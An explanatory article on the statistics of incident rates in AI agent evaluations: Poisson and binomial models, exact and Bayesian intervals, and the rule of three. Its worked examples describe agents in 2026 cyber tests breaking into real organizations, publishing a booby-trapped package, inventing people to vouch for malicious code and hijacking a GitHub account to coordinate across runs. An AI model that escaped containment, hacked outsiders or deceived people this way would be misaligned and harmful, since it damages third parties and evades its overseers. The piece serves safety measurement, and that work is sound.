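# Estimating and reporting incident rates from large AI agent evaluations

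## What is an incident rate, and why is a count not enough?

An incident rate is the number of times something harmful or unauthorized happened, divided by the number of chances it had to happen. Aviation authorities publish accidents per million flights, and hospitals publish infections per thousand patient-days. AI developers have begun to publish data from which similar rates could be calculated. They run very large numbers of tests on AI agents, search the records, and occasionally find a test in which an agent broke into someone else's computer system.

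A count of such events doesn't show how often they happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The cases illustrate what can go wrong, but there is no obvious total to divide them by, so we can't calculate a frequency from them. A count of zero is also hard to interpret without a total. In August 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That result would be reassuring if the scan covered a million tests, but it would mean very little if the scan covered only fifty.

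### Episodes and incidents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as web browsers, makes one decision after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to reach a goal. An agent evaluation tests how well the agent does this. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives debugging software and finding security flaws as typical problems.

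An episode is one run of an agent on one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and other sources use "run" or "session". The transcript is the complete record of an episode, including the model's reasoning and every command it issued. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. The distinction also matters for counting harm, because a transcript can show an agent attacking a server without showing whether the server was part of the test or belonged to a real company.

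Labs run so many episodes partly because the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results. For example, Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges. According to a summary of Anthropic's results titled *Cybench*, the company uses 35 of them and gave Claude Opus 4.6 thirty trials at each, which makes 1,050 episodes for one model on one benchmark. The total could plausibly reach six figures after multiplying by the other benchmarks, the other models and the unfinished versions of each model, and adding the small debugging runs that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends before any full run.

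A thousand episodes are enough to measure a success rate of 90 percent, but far too few to measure the rate of an event that happens once in fifty thousand episodes. An evaluator would expect to see such an event about once in 50 evaluations of that size. Rare incidents are found only when someone pools the transcripts from a whole evaluation campaign, meaning all the episodes run over some period on some set of models and environments. Labs ran most of those episodes to learn what the models could do, and the incidents are a by-product.

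An incident is an event that meets a stated definition of harm or unauthorized action, so the count depends heavily on that definition. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 a Claude model practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. This harmed real people, but a count of break-ins would leave it out because the model did not break into anything.

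### The July 2026 disclosure

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. On 30 July it described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and said it had reviewed 141,006 episodes.

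All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on another machine and tells the agent to break in and fetch it. The exercises ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Claude's prompts described each exercise as simulated and cut off from the internet. The machines were in fact online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and Claude looked for the flag on the systems of real organizations. The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its released products.

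For counting purposes, the events come down to this:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into one organization in four separate episodes of the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website.
- Claude Mythos 5 broke into a second organization in a single episode, after publishing a booby-trapped software package that the organization's security scanner installed.
- An internal research model broke into a third organization in a single episode.

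There were three incidents, three organizations, three models and six episodes. Counting incidents gives a rate of 3 in 141,006, or 1 in 47,002, while counting episodes gives 6 in 141,006, or 1 in 23,501. Both figures are correct. The first is useful for estimating how often a campaign produces a new case to investigate, and the second for estimating how often an episode goes wrong. Other units would give other figures, because the package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems and the research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one.

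Errors arise when the numerator counts a different unit from the one the text names. Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026), an article under a fictional byline, reported a containment failure in "1 in 47,002" sessions and said that three sessions had produced failures. Six had, so the rate per session should have been twice as high. The article also treated the 141,006 sessions as every capture-the-flag exercise that Anthropic had run that year, but Anthropic had described them as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. News coverage tended to omit the same details. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported three incidents and more than 141,000 runs, but didn't mention the six episodes or Anthropic's criterion for including runs.

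### Three terms behind every count

The number of incidents that a search turns up depends on three things: how many episodes gave an incident the chance to happen, how often it happened when it had the chance, and how often the search noticed. As an equation:

expected observed count = exposed episodes × probability of an incident per exposed episode × probability of detection

or, in symbols, E[X] = N × p × d.

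An exposed episode is one in which the incident was physically possible. An agent on a machine with no route to the internet cannot break into a distant company unless it first finds a way out. N counts only the exposed episodes, which may be far fewer than the episodes reviewed. The probability p is an average over the exposed episodes, since incidents are more likely in some tasks than in others. If we count distinct incidents, which can each span several episodes, p is better read as the average number of new incidents per exposed episode. Detection, d, is the share of true incidents that the search finds. The equation also assumes that every counted incident is genuine, since false alarms would require another term. That is a safe assumption here because three victims have been identified.

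Most people who quote an incident rate want p, but they usually have X divided by some total. The two are equal only if every episode in that total was exposed and the search found every incident. On those assumptions, the July count of three gives p = 1 in 47,002. Suppose instead, with numbers invented for illustration, that only 10,000 of the episodes had a working route to the internet and that the search caught half of the incidents. Then p is 3 / (10,000 × 0.5), or about 1 in 1,667, which is about 28 times the first figure.

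Anthropic's July disclosure supplied X in the equation, in both units. It also seemed to supply N, since it described the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published that September, used more cautious wording, referring to transcripts in which the company "believed" Claude could have obtained access. Neither phrase establishes how many of the machines were actually online. As for d, the July report did not estimate how many incidents the search would miss, and a fourth incident came to light in August. Victims were also unlikely to report an intrusion. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

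The news site btw.media made a similar complaint soon after the disclosure. It argued that 141,006 is the scope of a review and not the basis for a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity, and because Anthropic had not published its full search rules or an analysis of what they missed. It also argued that a percentage with many decimal places would create false precision. The objection to the decimal places seems right, but the objection to a rate seems too strong. A mixed set of episodes still has an average rate, which is worth knowing as long as nobody mistakes it for the rate of any particular model or task. The missing values of N and d are a more serious gap, because no one can calculate them from X.

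Evaluators can at least be open about d when they report a rate. Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts for agents that had cheated on their tests. They published the share of logs in which cheating had produced a successful solution, such as 0.3 percent on Cybench and 4.8 percent on an internal benchmark, and labelled the column "Lower Bound". In the notation above, they reported p × d without claiming that d was 1.

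### The binomial and Poisson models

The equation gives an expected count, which is the average over many hypothetical repetitions of the campaign. The count in any single campaign will be higher or lower by chance, and two standard probability models describe how much it varies.

Suppose that every exposed episode has the same probability p of containing an incident, and that what happens in one episode has no influence on any other. The chance that N episodes all pass without an incident is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Anthropic's guide does the same sum for successes: an agent that passes a task 75 percent of the time will pass three trials in a row about 42 percent of the time. Allowing for all the ways in which k affected episodes could be scattered among N gives the binomial distribution:

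P(X = k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

This is the distribution of heads in N tosses of a coin, except that this coin hardly ever lands heads. Its average is Np.

The Poisson distribution needs only one number, the expected count λ (lambda):

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

It does not require anybody to sort episodes into affected and unaffected. One episode may contain two incidents, and the exposure can be in hours instead of episodes, which is a reasonable choice when episodes vary greatly in length. (The ones behind the Anthropic incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, as Anthropic later reported.)

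For rare events, the choice between the binomial and Poisson models hardly matters. When p is tiny, (1 − p)^(N − k) is almost exactly e^(−Np). The fraction N! / (N − k)! is a product of k whole numbers that are all close to N, so it is almost exactly N^k. Substituting both into the binomial formula gives the Poisson formula with λ = Np. With N = 141,006 and p = 1 in 47,002, λ is 3, and the probability of seeing no incidents is 4.98 percent under either model. The two probabilities first differ in the sixth decimal place. By Le Cam's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most Np², which here is about 0.00006.

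Chance affects the count much more than the choice of model does. If the expected count is three, a campaign will produce exactly three incidents only 22 percent of the time, none about 5 percent of the time, and six or more about 8 percent of the time. A developer may therefore report three incidents one year and six the next without having changed anything.

Both models can easily account for imperfect detection. If a search finds each incident with probability d, independently of the rest, the observed count follows the same distribution with p × d in place of p. We can therefore estimate only the product p × d from the count, not p or d separately. A common incident that searches usually miss can produce the same data as a rare one that they always catch.

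The most worrying assumption in these formulas is that the events are independent. The four Opus 4.7 episodes shared a task, a target and the same coincidence of names, so counting them as four independent events would overstate the evidence they provide. Three incidents is the safer count to use, although even those three shared an evaluation partner and a misunderstanding about the network.

### Three different rates

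"The incident rate" may mean how often incidents occurred in an evaluation, how often they would occur if it were rerun, or how often they would occur outside the lab. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results can conflate different notions of a system's performance. Incident counts can be misread in the same way.

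The true incident rate in a campaign is the number of incidents that occurred, whether or not anyone found them, divided by the number of episodes. Chance affected how many incidents occurred, but that number is now fixed. An investigator who found every incident and had a complete list of episodes could calculate the rate exactly, so the only sources of uncertainty are missed incidents and a doubtful episode count.

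The probability models describe the rate in a repeat of the campaign. Chance matters here because the same models on the same tasks would not produce the same three incidents again. The conditions of the repeat also need to be specified, because they affect the expected count. If Irregular reran the exercises with the network properly sealed, N and the expected count would both drop to zero for incidents of this kind, but p, the models' tendency to attack real systems once they can reach them, would not change. A second campaign without such incidents would therefore be evidence that the network was better configured, but not that the models behaved better.

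A test rate is an even weaker guide to the rate in deployment, when customers use the agents for their own purposes, because the tasks, safeguards and users differ. In the July incidents, the task was to break into something, the usual safeguards were off and the prompt was wrong about the network. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. Live in the Future nonetheless multiplied 1 in 47,002 by an assumed 100,000 business sessions a day to get about 777 escapes a year. It acknowledged that the rate for ordinary work might be a hundred times lower, which would mean about eight escapes a year, and that nobody had measured it.

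## How uncertain is a rate based on a few incidents, or none?

Chance affects the count so much that a wide range of rates is plausible given the observed rate of 1 in 47,002. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below assume that episodes are independent and that the search found every incident. Neither assumption is quite true of the July 2026 review, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why the textbook error bar fails

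Evaluators who publish error bars for language models mostly rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard interval, which is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a pass-or-fail result, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed share and N is the number of episodes.

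Multiplying the shares and their standard errors by N converts them to event counts, which are easier to read. For a rare event, the standard error is then almost exactly the square root of the count. With three incidents, it is 1.73 and the interval is 3 ± 3.39, or −0.39 to 6.39, even though the number of break-ins can't be negative.

Cutting the interval off at zero would hide the problem without fixing it. Suppose the true expected count is three. About one campaign in five will then produce one incident or none, and the interval will miss the true value. After one incident, it reaches only 2.96. After none, it has no width, because its width is proportional to the square root of the count. The interval also misses in the few campaigns with nine or more incidents. Altogether, this "95 percent" interval contains the true value in only 80 percent of campaigns.

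*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the interval goes out of bounds whenever the observed share is below 1/(1 + N/z²), where z is 1.96. For large N this means fewer than 3.84 events, however many more episodes are run. The paper's main advice is less useful here because it concerns benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Miller's recipe likewise assumes only that there are many questions. A campaign of 141,006 episodes is large enough by both standards and still gets a nonsensical interval, because the number of incidents is what matters for rare events. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, uses the normal approximation only when more than 30 failures are expected, which seems a sensible rule for agents too.

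Some conferences already warn authors against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. A checklist reprinted in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes this warning, with negative error rates as the example.

Resampling doesn't help either. The bootstrap draws thousands of simulated campaigns at random from the observed episodes and measures how much their incident counts vary. It gives a range of 0 to 7 for three observed incidents, but 0 to 0 for none, because the simulated campaigns can only contain events that were observed.

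### Exact intervals

A better method checks each possible expected count against the data. An expected count of 0.1 is hard to believe after three incidents, because three or more would then turn up about once in 6,500 campaigns. An expected count of 20 is hard to believe for the opposite reason. The interval keeps every value that survives both checks, with a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end:

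P(X ≥ 3 | λ_low) = 0.025

P(X ≤ 3 | λ_high) = 0.025

Writing out the Poisson probabilities gives two equations, each with one unknown:

1 − e^(−λ_low) × (1 + λ_low + λ_low²/2) = 0.025

e^(−λ_high) × (1 + λ_high + λ_high²/2 + λ_high³/6) = 0.025

The solutions are λ_low = 0.62 and λ_high = 8.77. Dividing both by the 141,006 episodes gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 228,000 to about 1 in 16,000. The top of the range is 14 times the bottom.

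Statisticians call this the Garwood interval, after F. Garwood, who published it in 1936. For any count x, a spreadsheet can calculate it from the chi-squared distribution:

λ_low = ½ χ²(0.025; 2x) and λ_high = ½ χ²(0.975; 2x + 2)

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability q. If x is zero, the lower limit is zero.

The method is "exact" in the sense that its coverage never falls below 95 percent if the assumptions hold. The interval misses the true value only when the count falls in one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5 percent. Because counts are whole numbers, the tails usually have a lower probability than that, so the interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be. For example, if the true expected count is three, the interval contains it in 98.8 percent of campaigns.

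The Clopper-Pearson interval applies the same two checks to the binomial distribution. Its limits p_low and p_high solve:

Σ (k from x to N) of N!/(k!(N − k)!) × p_low^k × (1 − p_low)^(N − k) = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to x) of N!/(k!(N − k)!) × p_high^k × (1 − p_high)^(N − k) = 0.025

For three incidents in 141,006 episodes, the results differ from Garwood's by at most about 0.002 percent, so an evaluator can use whichever is more convenient.

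Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide and recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's 1927 approximation. Wilson's formula gives 1.02 to 8.82 expected events here, a much higher lower limit than Clopper-Pearson gives. For rare events, Clopper-Pearson still seems the better choice. The true success rates in their main simulation were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so hardly any were close to zero, where Wilson's interval performs worst. For example, if the true expected count is 0.17, a single incident puts the whole Wilson interval above the true value, and coverage drops to 84 percent.

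The same exact method applied to the six affected episodes gives 2.20 to 13.06 expected events, or 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. The upper limit is now only about six times the lower, because the formula treats the six episodes as independent. But the four Opus 4.7 episodes shared one exercise and one target, so we learn no more by counting episodes than by counting incidents.

Miller has a formula for results that come in related groups, and it shows how much this matters. Treating the four episodes as one group raises the standard error from 2.4 events to about 4.2. That is 71 percent of the estimate, compared with 58 percent when we count three incidents. The rate per episode is thus the less certain of the two, although its naive interval looks tighter. (The formula relies on the central limit theorem, so it can illustrate the problem but not supply a trustworthy interval.)

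### Adding what was known beforehand

An exact interval uses nothing except the count. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the data, and then updates it. The result is called the posterior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the usual version for failures that follow a Poisson process. The prior is a gamma distribution with two settings, a and b:

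prior(p) ∝ p^(a − 1) × e^(−bp)

The probability of seeing x incidents in N episodes is proportional to p^x × e^(−Np). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

posterior(p) ∝ p^(a + x − 1) × e^(−(b + N)p)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *N* in place of *b*. The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier campaign with *a* incidents in *b* episodes. The posterior's average is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *N*), and its middle 95 percent is called a credible interval. If the prior is right, the true rate lies in that interval with 95 percent probability. An exact interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95 percent describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many campaigns.

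The Jeffreys prior is a common choice for an analyst who wants to assume very little. It sets a to ½ and b to 0, and its form was chosen so that the answer would be the same whether the analyst works with the rate or with some transformation of it, such as its logarithm. For contrast, imagine a developer who treats past experience as worth one incident in 500,000 episodes, so that a is 1 and b is 500,000. The ranges below are for a campaign of 141,006 episodes:

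| Incidents | Exact interval | Jeffreys prior | Prior worth 1 in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 287 million to 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 25 million to 1 in 174,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 167,000 to 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 588,000 to 1 in 73,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 15,000 |

The choice among vague priors matters only when there are very few incidents. At zero incidents, a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely (a = 1, b = 0), gives an upper limit 47 percent higher than the Jeffreys prior does. The difference falls to 10 percent at three incidents and 1 percent at thirty.

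With the informative prior, the posterior average is a weighted average of the prior rate and the observed rate. The prior's weight is b/(b + N), or 78 percent here, however many incidents occur. Even after thirty incidents, the developer's range would lie entirely below the Jeffreys range. But the prior predicted only about 0.3 incidents, so thirty would show that the earlier episodes weren't comparable, and the developer should discard the prior.

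Littlewood and Strigini point out that an analyst can't avoid choosing a prior by shrinking a and b towards zero. In the case that matters most, when there are no incidents, the posterior's total probability becomes infinite, so it is no longer a valid probability distribution. They fall back on the uniform prior, which implies that after any period without failures, there is a 50 percent chance that the next failure-free period will be at least as long. After 141,006 episodes without an incident, the chance of another 141,006 without one would be 50 percent with the uniform prior, 71 percent with Jeffreys and 82 percent with the developer's prior.

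### The rule of three

With zero incidents, the lower limit is zero and the only question is how high the rate could be. A campaign of N episodes comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this to 5 percent and take logarithms:

N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is 2.996/N, or about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. The table above gives a higher limit, 3.69/N, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 percent at each end. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5 percent at the upper end.

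Under this rule, a search that finds no incidents, such as METR's, can rule out lower rates the more episodes it covers. Fifty episodes without an incident would rule out only rates above about 6 percent, while a million would rule out rates above about 1 in 334,000.

The rule also gives the number of incident-free episodes needed to support a claim. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million, or 21 campaigns the size of Anthropic's, and raising the confidence for that limit to 99 percent takes 4.6 million. The car industry uses the same formula. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the safety standard ISO 21448 sets the required test distance at −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable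 rate of harm and α is the permitted chance of passing an unsafe system.

A test can also allow some incidents if the evaluator sets the number in advance. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the evaluator needs 4.7 million episodes if the test allows one incident, 6.3 million if it allows two and 7.8 million if it allows three.

An agent can meet the target and still be likely to fail such a test. The test is designed so that an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in a million, which just misses the target, has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3 million episodes without an incident. But an agent with half that rate will also fail most of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, an agent needs a true rate of about 1 in 13 million.

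### The limits of proof by testing

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

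They also considered whether programmers could do better by fixing each bug and predicting future reliability from the trend. Extrapolating the trend in one set of test programs, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from the first program, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in real data. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so clean episodes from before the fix can't simply be added to those from after it.

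Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If any deaths occurred, the fleet would have to drive farther.

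Estimating a rate accurately takes much more data than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a 95% interval of plus or minus 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)² events, or about 96. At the death rate for human drivers, observing that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. At an incident rate of 1 in 47,002 episodes, observing 96 incidents would take about 4.5 million episodes, 32 times as many as Anthropic reviewed.

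AI agents are easier to test than aircraft or cars in that developers can run many copies at once. If an episode lasts ten hours, like the shortest of those behind the July incidents, three million episodes take 30 million hours. Running 10,000 agents in parallel would finish them in about four months, which would be expensive but not unreasonable. A target of one in a billion would still be impractical, since the same number of agents would need more than 300 years.

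In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after twenty years and noted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works and whether the software that judges the results can be trusted. They also objected to people citing their earlier paper for a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. The Anthropic incidents are a good example of the equipment problem. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and running millions more episodes would not have made the assumption of a sealed network any more accurate.

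### Can other evidence reduce the burden?

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini as saying that the RAND conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. But developers also have design reviews, simulations and separate safety systems, and a Bayesian analysis can include this evidence in the prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, examined how much this helps. They asked only how confident the assessor is, before road testing, that the system meets a demanding engineering goal, because they thought most of the shape of a complete prior would be guesswork. Many priors are consistent with any given answer, so they used the one that led to the most pessimistic conclusion.

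For cars, their goal was a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. With 90 percent prior confidence that the cars met this goal, they needed 69 million fatality-free miles to show that the cars were as safe as people, a quarter of the RAND figure. With 10 percent prior confidence, they needed 476 million miles. A uniform prior gave almost exactly the RAND figure.

When no failures occur, their result reduces to a short formula. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal and p the limit to be shown with 95 percent confidence. The number of clean trials is then approximately:

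n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is the ratio of 95 percent to 5 percent. For an agent, suppose the limit is 1 in a million and the goal is 1 in 100 million. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the agent meets the goal needs about 755,000 episodes without an incident, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs 5.2 million. The break-even point is roughly 50 percent, so prior evidence reduces the testing needed only if the assessor already thinks the agent is more likely than not to be 100 times safer than required.

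The saving also disappears after a single failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, after one death, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles would take 3.9 billion miles with the strong prior and 1.15 billion with the uniform prior. The saving came from the prior belief that the system is extremely safe, and one failure is strong evidence against that belief. In the agent example, one incident among the 755,000 episodes would cut the assessor's confidence from 95 percent to 15 percent or less.

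The argument therefore depends on whether strong prior confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini gave an example in which an observer sees 1,000 hours of failure-free running and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only about 4 percentage points. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing road testing, including Bayesian methods, and found that none could fully replace it.

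Prior evidence can therefore reduce the burden by a moderate factor when a good track record supports it. For AI agents, the record is short and not very encouraging. Before July 2026, Anthropic would presumably have been highly confident that its test machines were offline, since it told Claude so in its prompts.

### When incidents decide what gets counted

All the intervals so far assume that the incidents did not affect when the evaluator started counting, stopped counting or published the result, but in practice they often do.

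If a developer runs episodes until the first incident and then stops, dividing one by the number of episodes usually overestimates the rate, because the count always ends on an incident. The overestimate is about 44 percent in a typical campaign, but the average is much higher because a few campaigns stop very early. For a true rate of 1 in 47,002, the average estimate is about 11 times the true rate. Stopping at the third incident instead overstates the rate by half on average. It also changes the exact interval for three incidents from 0.62–8.77 expected events to 0.62–7.22.

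A developer who hopes for a clean result is tempted to extend a failed test. Betschinske and colleagues note that this raises the chance of passing an unsafe system above the test's stated level. Suppose an agent's true rate is exactly 1 in a million, and a test of 3 million episodes is designed so that such an agent passes only 5 percent of the time. If one incident occurs, the developer extends the test to 4.7 million episodes, which would have been enough had the plan allowed one incident from the start. This option raises the agent's chance of passing to 7.6 percent. Allowing a second extension on the same principle raises it to 9.4 percent, and with no limit on extensions the agent is certain to pass eventually.

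With a fixed prior, a Bayesian analysis of three incidents in 141,006 episodes gives the same posterior whether the evaluator planned the number of episodes or stopped at the third incident, because the two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. The result can still be misleading if the prior is bad or if readers see only some of the campaigns.

If a developer searches its records because it already knows of an incident, the search is certain to find at least one, and counting that incident inflates the rate. The simplest correction is to exclude it and estimate the rate from the rest of the campaign. Choosing the start date after learning when the incidents occurred has a similar effect. The earliest of the Anthropic incidents date to April 2026, but the company had been running cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025. Starting the count in April 2026 would leave out the earlier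 episodes because they had no incidents.

The July review does fairly well on these points because it was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure rather than by a known incident of Anthropic's own. Anthropic did halt its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. But some of the incidents were already months old, and the timing of the halt depended mainly on when OpenAI published, so it is reasonable to treat the number of episodes as fixed.

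The effect of selective publication is harder to judge. Suppose many developers each review a campaign with an expected count of 0.1 incidents, and publish only if they find any. About nine in ten will find none and publish nothing. The rest will report 1.05 incidents on average, more than ten times the expected count. An outsider who sees only the published reviews would conclude that incidents are common.

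If we know that a result would have been published only with a count of at least one, we can correct for this selection by dividing each Poisson probability by 1 − e^(−λ), the chance of at least one incident. A published count of one then gives very little information about how low the rate might be, and the best estimate of λ falls to zero. For three incidents, the best estimate falls only from 3 to 2.82. The lower limit moves more, from 1 in 228,000 to about 1 in 345,000, while the upper limit stays at about 1 in 16,000. Anthropic hasn't said whether it would have published a review that found no incidents, so the wider range is safer to quote if selective publication is a concern. Developers could remove the doubt by announcing a review before starting it and committing to publish the result even if the count is zero.

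## Which episodes belong in the denominator?

All the intervals so far use a denominator of 141,006, the number of runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, disclosed that agents had acted out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). In September, Anthropic said that it had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and now knew of four incidents.

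| Count | Could the agents reach the internet? | Rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July: 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | Anthropic thought it possible | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| AISI, August: 10 affected runs in 122 | Yes, deliberately | 1 in 12 | 1 in 25 to 1 in 7 |
| Anthropic, September: 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | Possible signs of it in 9.2 million | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 441 million to 1 in 47 million |

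The highest rate is about ten million times the lowest, and the intervals don't come close to overlapping. All three can still be right because they are rates of different things. AISI's figure is the share of runs that went wrong when agents had a hard hacking task, an open connection and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's September figure averages over a huge archive that includes many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as the environments in which Anthropic trains its models. In most of those transcripts, the agent presumably had no chance to break into anything.

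Suppose, for illustration, that Claude went wrong in 8.2 percent of exposed runs in Anthropic's tests, the same share as in AISI's. The six affected runs in the July count would then imply about 73 exposed runs among the 141,006, and the seven known by September would imply about 85 among the 481 million. The same behavior could then produce all three rates, which would differ only because the share of runs with a way out differed. The real numbers are surely not 73 and 85, since the models, tasks and prompts weren't the same, but the published rates don't rule out this kind of explanation.

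The numerators differ too. Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI counted runs in which an agent did anything unsanctioned to outsiders, whether or not it succeeded. The fourth Anthropic incident shouldn't be added to the July count either, because it happened in January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. "4 in 141,006" would include an episode in the numerator that isn't in the denominator. The 481 million figure includes logs from subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work, so one episode can leave several transcripts and the figure isn't a count of episodes.

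### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network that an agent tries to break into, with a new one. Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and five other models in the remaining 44. The agents worked inside virtual machines with open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

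The agents had no specific instruction to leave the open internet alone or to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within scope.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine runs, which matches the run count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

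Ten affected runs in 122 is 8.2 percent, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 4.0 to 14.6 percent. For Mythos 5 alone, nine in 43 is 20.9 percent (interval 10.0 to 36.0 percent). The overall rate therefore depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, we would expect about 26 affected runs instead of ten.

Both intervals are too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs' summary of AISI's technical report, one agent exposed an access token for its GitHub account on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol's run was among those that recovered the token. The exact method requires independent runs, but here the chance that a run went wrong depended partly on what other runs had left behind.

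The 122 runs in the denominator come from the exercise in which the alarm went off, so the 8.2 percent rate describes only that exercise. To estimate how often AISI's cyber tests go wrong in general, we would need to add its earlier exercises, including those with open internet access and no incidents. AISI said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behavior.

### From an open network to a harmed outsider

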